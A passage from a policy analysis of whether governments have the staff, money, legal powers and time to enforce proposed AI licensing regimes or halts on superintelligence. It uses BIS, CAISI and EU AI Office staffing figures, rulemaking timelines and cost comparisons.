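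The requests show that the office is willing to start investigations, but it needs few people to send them and more to read the answers. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the office may also have to evaluate the model itself. With about 36 evaluators, it could probably evaluate only a few models at a time.

It therefore has to choose what to examine. Touzet wants it to concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in Dagens PS against spending all enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, because the law covers many other risks. The regulator could in principle follow both pieces of advice, since the most capable models also raise the other risks, but a small team would struggle to test each model for all of them.

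Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code that sets out how to show compliance with the law. Meta refused, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Soares reports. Officials have to work out whether a non-signatory's own methods satisfy the law, which probably takes longer than checking a company's methods against the code.

### Export-control staff at BIS

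BIS is the only one of the four bodies that already runs a licensing system. Exporters apply to sell controlled goods, and officials from BIS and the Defense, Energy and State Departments review the applications. BIS agents investigate suspected violations. In *Export Controls* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 585 funded positions at BIS in fiscal 2024, including 218 in the unit that handles licences and rules and 247 in enforcement. The licensing unit had gained one position since 2013, while the United States had introduced controls on AI chips and many new controls on exports to Russia.

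On 14 July 2026, the head of BIS told Congress that its enforcement unit had 299 positions, $122 million and 25 officials stationed abroad (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He said the unit's staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that it should be "orders of magnitude larger".

GAO found 52 of BIS's funded positions vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, which left about 533 employees. BIS has since lost 101 people, or 19%, according to a Bloomberg analysis that Tom's Hardware summarises. That would leave about 430. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites more than 20 unnamed people and reports turnover of nearly 20% among the staff who write rules and process licences. BIS was also vetting Nvidia's exports to China and the Middle East and investigating industries for the president's tariffs.

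Hiring alone might not clear the delays. Tom's Hardware reports that Kessler insists on personally examining nearly every licence application. If so, additional reviewers would mostly make the backlog awaiting his review grow faster.

The workload of BIS officers stationed abroad is a rough guide to how much a small inspectorate can do. BIS completed 1,840 checks on exported goods and their buyers in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and these officers carried out about 88% of them, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. If BIS had 25 of these officers that year too, they averaged about 65 checks each, which is closer to the low case for data centre visits than to the high one.

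But these checks are simpler than the ones the AI plans would need. They cover many kinds of exports besides AI chips, and almost all took place after shipment, to confirm that the buyer had the goods and was using them as the licence allowed. An officer can confirm that a server is in the right building without learning what code it runs.

For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress to raise the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from $235 million to $450 million and its staff to 1,077 positions, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Enforcement would grow from 299 positions to 669, with 65 officials abroad. Only 38 of the new positions would be for specialised engineers. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler wants these engineers to support enforcement by doing technical assessments and helping decide on licences, while *More Guards, No Guides* predicts that they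 will serve as expert witnesses in criminal trials. According to Mondaq, the request contains nothing to reduce the backlog of licence applications.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has defended the expense by telling Congress that enforcement agents bring in between three and ten times their cost in fines each year. Penalties in 2025 came to $324 million, a little under three times the unit's current budget, though agents' salaries are only part of that budget. Penalties also vary greatly, from $16 million in all of 2024 to $252 million in one recent settlement with the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, by Kessler's figures. An agency could not safely plan its payroll around such irregular income, even if the law let it keep the money.

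BIS does not have a long-term estimate of the staff it needs either. GAO found that BIS last tried to produce one in 2016, when it listed its tasks, how often it performed them and how long they took. That plan was supposed to guide budgets from 2018 to 2022, but BIS never mentioned it in its budget requests for those years. Since then BIS has mostly assessed its needs one year at a time.

### Pay, conflicts of interest and hiring time

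Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that it is hard to recruit people who can test AI models because they could easily earn more in industry, according to FedScoop. The EU has the same problem. Its rigid pay scales are a large part of why the AI Office hires slowly, Dagens PS reports. Even the top of either government's ordinary pay scale is below what AI companies pay.

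Kratsios wants experts to join government for "tours of duty". A researcher who would refuse lower pay for a whole career might accept it for two years. The US Tech Force, a federal scheme, similarly recruits technologists for temporary jobs. But a general programme for engineers won't necessarily attract the few people who can find dangerous abilities in a new model, and temporary staff take their knowledge with them when they leave. BIS officials could not tell GAO whether anyone had used the 2016 staffing plan after 2017, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

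After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS used emergency funding to create 57 temporary positions. By the end of fiscal 2024 it had converted 56 of them to fill vacant permanent jobs, 26 in enforcement and 30 in the unit that handles licences, according to GAO. Emergency money can therefore strengthen an agency quickly if permanent positions are available afterwards. This would be harder to repeat with AI researchers, who have better-paid alternatives than most export analysts.

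Conflict-of-interest rules also make it harder to hire from AI companies. A researcher who kept shares in a developer would usually have to stay out of decisions about it, which would make them much less useful because so few companies train the largest models. Looser rules would let CAISI recruit more people with recent experience, but their judgements would be easier to challenge.

A past job in the industry can also be a political problem. Transformer reports that Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was removed after four days partly because of the administration's hostility towards that company. His removal may deter other candidates, including those who would have accepted the salary.

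Staff also need security clearances before they can do classified work, such as some tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. An agency that hired most of its staff at once could give them other work while they waited, but it would have few people for the most sensitive tests in its first months.

Past growth suggests that adding staff can be slow. BIS gained 182 funded positions between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024. The 2027 request would add 370 in one year to its enforcement unit alone. Most of those would be for agents and analysts, who are probably easier to find than AI researchers.

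### New bodies and money since October 2026

On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Trump had said in September that he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the US military (AFP, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026), but so far it is only a task force. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*).

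The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. It will also review how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents, and suggest improvements that need no new legal powers. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the task force will not be a research laboratory. The administration does not appear to have announced a staff or budget for it.

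Clayton has no background in the technology industry, but he knows how a regulator works from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, when it brought more than 2,300 enforcement cases. Kupor could also be useful because his office oversees federal hiring. However, their main task is to keep the United States ahead in AI, and Trump has resisted tighter regulation. The administration has not said how it will monitor the voluntary safety pact that AI companies signed in September, according to the Associated Press.

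CAISI's budget had not grown by November. According to Transformer, the House bill that would double the budget to $20 million could not go higher because a procedural rule limits such bills to a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. FedScoop instead reports that Obernolte withdrew an amendment for $100 million because it was not yet possible to know exactly what CAISI would need.

BIS has better funding prospects. A House spending bill would give it the full $450 million, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats, but there is no sign yet of a final appropriation for fiscal 2027. Its work has already increased with a rule it issued on 16 November, which adds controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data centres whose computing power customers use remotely, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing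 Capabilities*. To enforce the remote-access controls, officials will need to find out where the chips are and who is using them.

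## How missing capacity estimates affect feasibility

CAISI, the EU AI Office and BIS are all short of staff, and the authors of the main plans do not estimate how many more people they would need. It would be easy to conclude that the plans cannot work, but the evidence supports only a weaker claim. It has three premises:

1. A licensing or halt plan prevents harm only if officials apply its rules.
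2. Applying the rules takes a certain amount of staff, money, expertise, legal power and access.
3. The plan's authors have not shown that this capacity can exist by the time the rules take effect.

If all three are true, the plan's feasibility is unproven. To show that the plan is infeasible, a critic would have to show that governments could not build the capacity in time. For example, a scheme that needs 300 experts is infeasible if only 100 qualified people would ever take the job, but unproven if nobody has worked out either number.

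### Whether rules work without officials

Companies obey some rules with hardly any supervision. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describe a reporting rule, proposed by BIS under President Biden, that would have required about five companies to email the bureau every few months. A large company would probably comply without inspections because its lawyers and investors would insist on it.

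The first premise is therefore too strong for simple reporting rules. It holds much better for plans to prevent superintelligence, which assume that a single project could cause a catastrophe. Even if 95% of developers obeyed a ban, the other 5% could still build superintelligence, whereas a tax law with the same level of compliance would still raise most of the money.

Even a perfectly enforced rule could fail if it targets the wrong thing. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, ask whether complying with proposed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing rules would reduce the targeted harm at a reasonable cost, and whether compliance is possible at all. They warn that a government that ignores technical and institutional limits will get "window dressing" at best. They mostly leave aside whether Congress would pass the rules, so their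 doubts would apply even if political support were strong.

### How much capacity the rules need

The second premise is hard to dispute, but how much capacity regulators need depends heavily on how the rules are designed. A higher threshold, automatic approval for modified models or reliable sensors in data centres could each remove much of the work, so the rough estimates for licensing range from about 40 people to about 2,060.

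Guha and colleagues say a licensing body needs enough expertise to set criteria, approve applications, watch for violations and revoke licences. They expect more AI systems to meet the criteria as training becomes cheaper, and they think applications and renewals could overwhelm the body. This worry seems exaggerated for new models above 10^25 FLOP, because developers may produce only a few dozen a year. It is more convincing for modified versions of those models, and for new models if the regulator has to keep lowering its threshold.

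The FDA shows that a government can license many AI products. It had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, including 221 in 2023, up from 64 in 2018. But reviewers know what a medical device is for, so they can test it for that use. Guha and colleagues compare such testing to car crash tests, which imitate common accidents. A general-purpose model has no single use to imitate, so its reviewers would have to decide what to test as well as whether the model passes.

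Developers also update their models often, and someone has to decide when an update needs a new licence. The FDA has begun to let medical device manufacturers describe some future changes in their first application, so that one approval covers them. An AI regulator could save a lot of work this way, but only for changes that developers can predict. They may not know in advance how an update will affect a general-purpose model's abilities.

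Guha and colleagues recommend two measures that need fewer officials than licensing. Companies could report harmful incidents to the government, as airlines and drug makers do, and independent auditors could check companies' claims. But the auditing industry is still very young, and a government would need staff to oversee it. Incident reports also arrive after something has gone wrong, so they are a poor substitute for a halt meant to prevent an irreversible disaster.

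### Whether the capacity can exist in time

The third premise depends on each plan's deadlines. Aguirre gives the US government about a year to set up a register and the first chip rules. S. 2938 gives the Energy Department 90 days to open its testing programme. Inspectors under MIRI's agreement would start work on the first day.

Published estimates of how long it takes to build a regulator are vague but much less optimistic than plans with short deadlines. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief based on research by Guha and colleagues, puts the time needed to set up a licensing agency, its criteria and its testing standards at "months, if not years". Winter and Bullock expect it to take years to recruit scarce experts, arrange secure testing and design suitable legal powers. These estimates are judgements by people who study regulation, not measurements. A determined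 government might be quicker, but plans that rely on this need some evidence that it could be.

Part of the delay comes from writing the rules. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal obstacles to licensing AI models and classifying AI research in the United States. Mark and Scher support both policies, and Scher also co-wrote MIRI's halt agreement, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), MIRI presents the work as a starting point because the subject is outside its team's expertise.

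Congress would first have to pass a law. Under the major questions doctrine, a US agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that existing powers could not support a complete licensing regime. The need for a new law affects Aguirre's timetable. A president might be able to start the register by executive order, since Biden's order relied on an existing law to collect similar information, but binding limits on training would be much easier to challenge.

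The agency would then have to write its rules. By default, Mark and Scher explain, an important rule goes through these steps after the agency has drafted it:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Review by the White House budget office | Up to 90 days |
| Public comment | Usually 30 to 60 days, but up to 180 for complex rules |
| Replies to the comments and a final draft | No fixed limit |
| Second review by the budget office | Up to 90 days |

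If both reviews take the full 90 days, the steps with a time limit add up to between 210 and 360 days. The agency also needs approval before it can send companies a standard set of questions. Mark and Scher say getting this approval can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. Some of that time could overlap with the other steps, but the agency might have to repeat the approval process whenever it changed its safety requirements.

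All of this takes staff who would not be included in a count of licence reviewers. A court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency overlooked an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence. Scientists would therefore have to assemble evidence for every threshold and test, and lawyers would have to be ready to defend it. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is easy to apply, but officials would still have to explain why they chose it instead of 10^24 or 10^26.

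Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the AI regulator from most of these procedures. US law already allows shortcuts for military matters, foreign affairs and emergencies, and agencies use them often. But courts can reject these shortcuts. A judge blocked a Covid-19 rule requiring masks on public transport, partly because the agency had skipped public comment without good enough reason. An exemption written into the law would be safer from legal challenge and would save months without extra hiring.

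Restrictions on research would face a harder legal test. If the US government tried to stop scientists from publishing AI research, courts would presume the restriction violated the right to free speech. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. MIRI's agreement would restrict the research itself as well as its publication, so the United States would need experts who could explain to a judge why a particular line of research is dangerous. If the government lost in court, it might not be able to carry out part of a treaty it had signed.

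### What happens when a licensing office is understaffed

Smith argues that the success of a licensing regime depends as much on how a government implements it as on its terms. The effect of a staff shortage depends on what happens to unreviewed applications. If developers have to wait, the shortage delays them.

Suppose an office can review 20 models a year but receives 40 applications. After three years it has 60 applications waiting, and a new applicant would wait three years for an answer. By then the model would be obsolete, so most companies would stop applying.

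The result would be an unplanned halt, with no conditions for ending it, no exceptions for medical research and no inspectors looking for secret projects. It would affect companies according to when they applied for licences, not how dangerous their models were. Companies that already had licences would benefit, since they could keep selling older models while competitors waited.

Licensing delays could make released models less safe. Guha and colleagues point out that developers use updates to fix security flaws. If each significant update needed a new licence, a model with a known flaw could stay in use for months while the fix awaited approval.

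Backlogs could also cause legal trouble. If a court treats a licence to release a model as a restriction on speech, Mark and Scher expect it to require clear standards, a prompt decision, a chance to appeal and a government justification for any refusal. A three-year wait would not be prompt, so a shortage of reviewers could give a developer grounds to challenge the whole scheme. The risk is smaller if the court decides that the rules don't depend on the content of the model's output.

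Under pressure to cut delays, the office may be tempted to clear its backlog by approving models after a superficial review. The FDA's history offers some evidence that faster reviews can be weaker. Its median review time for new drugs was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, according to figures cited by Guha and colleagues. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, but researchers found that the agency may have saved some of that time by relying on less evidence. The two figures don't cover exactly the same drugs, and an agency can also get faster by hiring people or working more efficiently.

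A careless approval can be worse than no licence, because customers would take it as evidence that someone had checked the model. Under Aguirre's plan, complying with regulations would eventually protect a developer from strict liability. If the regulator approved a dangerous model after a poor review, people harmed by the model could find it harder to claim compensation.

### What happens when a ban is understaffed

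A ban with too few inspectors leaves violations undetected. Suppose five groups are secretly training forbidden models, and inspectors have a one-in-five chance of finding each of them. The inspectors would find at least one group about 67% of the time, which might look like successful enforcement. But they would find all five about once in 3,000 times. The arrests might deter other groups, but the groups that inspectors missed could keep training.

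This kind of failure is also harder to notice. When a licensing office falls behind, companies complain to newspapers and politicians, who can press for more staff, but nobody complains when inspectors fail to find a secret data centre. Inspectors would report few violations whether everyone obeyed the ban or they missed most of the people breaking it. A government could respond to the low number by cutting the inspection budget.

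Licensing has the same weakness, since developers can avoid applying. Guha and colleagues consider AI licensing especially easy to evade, particularly outside the United States, and point out that companies have altered products to get around export controls. An understaffed licensing office could therefore delay honest applicants and still miss developers who evade licensing. It would probably assign staff to applications before looking for hidden developers, because applicants ask about their cases.

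A staff shortage would weaken MIRI's agreement less at declared data centres, where the owner must switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check. Aguirre's chip controls would also keep working for a while without enough officials, but there would be few auditors to notice if the chip seller made exceptions for its customers.

### Expert judgement and inspection

A ban with a clear limit seems to need fewer experts than a licensing regime. An inspector who finds 10,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse can tell that something is wrong without understanding AI safety. But a licence reviewer has to judge whether a developer's evidence is good enough, and two competent reviewers may disagree.

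On the earlier workload assumptions, experts make up a smaller share of the staff for MIRI's halt than for licensing, but the halt needs more of them because its total staff is much larger. People who review training plans, test models or question researchers make up about 15–18% of the licensing staff (6 to 375 people) and 5–8% of the halt's staff (about 56 to 2,100 people). The halt would need even more of these experts if ordinary inspectors could not tell from sensors what a data centre was doing.

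The halt needs these experts to enforce its restrictions on research and to approve medium-sized training runs. Without those rules, it would need far fewer experts, but better algorithms would gradually let people build dangerous models below the limit.

Bans save expert time only when inspectors can measure what is banned. A ban on superintelligence with no compute limit, such as the one in the British bill, therefore takes at least as much judgement to apply as a licensing rule.

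### Leaving the staffing to legislators

Supporters can fairly reply that early plans normally leave staffing to legislators. An essay or draft treaty is meant to persuade governments to act, and officials know far more than campaigners about salaries, offices and hiring rules. A budget could also give opponents an easy target, as with S. 2938. Guha and colleagues recognise a similar danger in Congress, where disagreement over details may prevent any law from passing.

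Some details in the proposals depend on the regulator's capacity. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because a lower one would be harder to enforce. A one-year deadline makes sense only if an agency can hire people and write rules within a year. These numbers rest on assumptions about the regulator, which readers could judge better if the proposals stated them.

Legislators may not supply the missing estimates either. S. 2938 leaves the question to the Energy Department, which could answer it in a sentence. Outside groups can do this work, as the Institute for Progress did when it published a staffing estimate for CAISI with its calculations. Authors who worry that opponents will attack an estimate could publish it separately and revise it as better information becomes available.

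### Whether an alarmed government would pay

Another reply is that any government alarmed enough to license or halt AI would also pay to enforce the rules. There is a lot of truth in this. Mark and Scher recall that the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon led to the creation of the Federal Aviation Administration. They also mention Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines, which began two months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

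But both responses came during or after a disaster, while the AI plans are meant to prevent one. Mark and Scher themselves argue that, with AI, waiting for a catastrophe could mean acting too late. The vaccine programme also paid companies for work they already wanted to do, whereas an AI regulator would have to recruit people from companies whose work it might stop.

A frightened government may also lose interest once the immediate danger seems to have passed. The Defense Production Act, a US law from the Korean War, lets agencies train a reserve of outside executives who can join the government in an emergency. LawAI found that the reserve had no active units and that underfunding and mismanagement had weakened it since the Cold War. An AI halt might last for decades, so its inspectors would need funding long after the public stopped paying attention.

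Winter and Bullock would start earlier, with governments spending almost without limit now on expertise, testing and access to information, but avoiding heavy regulation until it is clearly necessary. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted could be worth its cost, given how much might depend on AI. They also want governments to employ more experts than current rules require, so that some are available in an emergency.

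They oppose strict licensing for now and think an international treaty banning the most advanced AI has no realistic chance in the near future. Their agreement that governments need more capacity is therefore useful evidence, since they don't want that capacity for a halt. Supporters of a halt would object that companies could build superintelligence while governments were still preparing. But they could still accept the hiring programme, because the same testers and engineers would be useful under either approach.

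### The cost beside AI spending

Supporters can also point out that enforcement would be cheap compared with what companies spend on AI. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026. An illustrative agency budget of $1 billion a year would equal about 0.14% of that.

The Institute for Progress used a figure of $351,000 per person. At that rate, $1 billion would pay for about 2,850 people, more than the high estimate for licensing and more than twice the low estimate for a halt. The high estimate for a halt, about 25,300 people, would cost $8.9 billion, only about 1.2% of the companies' planned spending. Inspectors would probably cost less than AI specialists, but their equipment and travel would add to the total.

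The comparison shows that rich countries can afford the work. A halt would cost the economy far more through unused data centres and cancelled products than through inspectors' salaries. But a legislature would have to pass a tax or a fee to give any of the companies' money to a regulator. Legislatures also weigh an agency's budget against spending on hospitals and defence rather than against Microsoft's spending on data centres.

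Even a well-funded regulator cannot hire skilled staff immediately. Winter and Bullock call higher funding for AI regulators "necessary, but not sufficient". A $1 billion agency could in principle pay 100 leading researchers $2 million each and have 80% of its budget left. But the law would have to allow such salaries, and security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules would still delay or deter some recruits.

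One section of the Defense Production Act lets agencies hire people outside the ordinary civil-service system and pay them more, according to LawAI. When LawAI wrote, the act was due to expire in September 2025, so a plan that relied on it would also need Congress to renew it. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve of private-sector experts who could advise the government in an emergency. That could help in a sudden crisis, but reservists who work for AI companies would have a conflict of interest in deciding on their own employers' licences.

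Rapid hiring by a new agency could also weaken existing ones. Guha and colleagues count at least eight US agencies with some authority over AI and advise against creating a single AI regulator above them, partly because experts are scarce. If a new licensing body hired 30 testers from CAISI, the government would gain licence reviewers without increasing the number of people who could test a model. To increase that number, the government would have to recruit from companies and universities or train new people, and both take time.

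### What a usable estimate would contain

None of these replies removes the need for an estimate, but the estimate doesn't have to be exact. It has to show a legislator what the work is and which assumptions matter most. The example below is for a hypothetical office that licenses training runs above 10^25 FLOP. It uses the earlier workload assumptions, with an invented start date and fallback.

| Part of the estimate | Example |
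|---|---|
| Tasks | Write the rules, review risk plans, test models, decide on updates, find unlicensed developers and defend decisions in court |
| Volume | 20 to 80 new models a year, plus a separate estimate for updates |
| Skills | 6 to 250 reviewers who can assess advanced models, plus lawyers and investigators |
| Cost | $2 million to $88 million a year for the reviewers, with other staff and computing added separately |
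| Start date | Companies must apply once the rules are final and the first 30 reviewers are in place |
| Fallback | If the wait exceeds 60 days, models below 10^26 FLOP need only registration until the backlog clears |

Before a legislature votes on the full budget, trial reviews could narrow the wide range in the estimated number of reviewers needed. The estimate should also separate current government employees from people the government would have to recruit. Otherwise, several plans could count on the same few testers at CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute.

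A licence requirement should take effect when the licensing office is ready, but no later than a fixed deadline. If the requirement applies from the day the law passes, companies may have to stop work while the office is still hiring. Waiting indefinitely for enough staff would let opponents prevent the rules from ever taking effect by withholding money. A legislature could set the deadline and require the government to report every few months how many posts remained empty.

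Drafters' priorities matter most in the choice of fallback. The example accepts more risk from smaller models so that reviewers can concentrate on larger ones. ControlAI might prefer to make every developer wait, while the senators behind S. 5616 would have let companies release models that nobody had reviewed. A halt proposal could include estimates of the share of hidden clusters that inspectors would miss and of how long the ban could last before that share became too dangerous.
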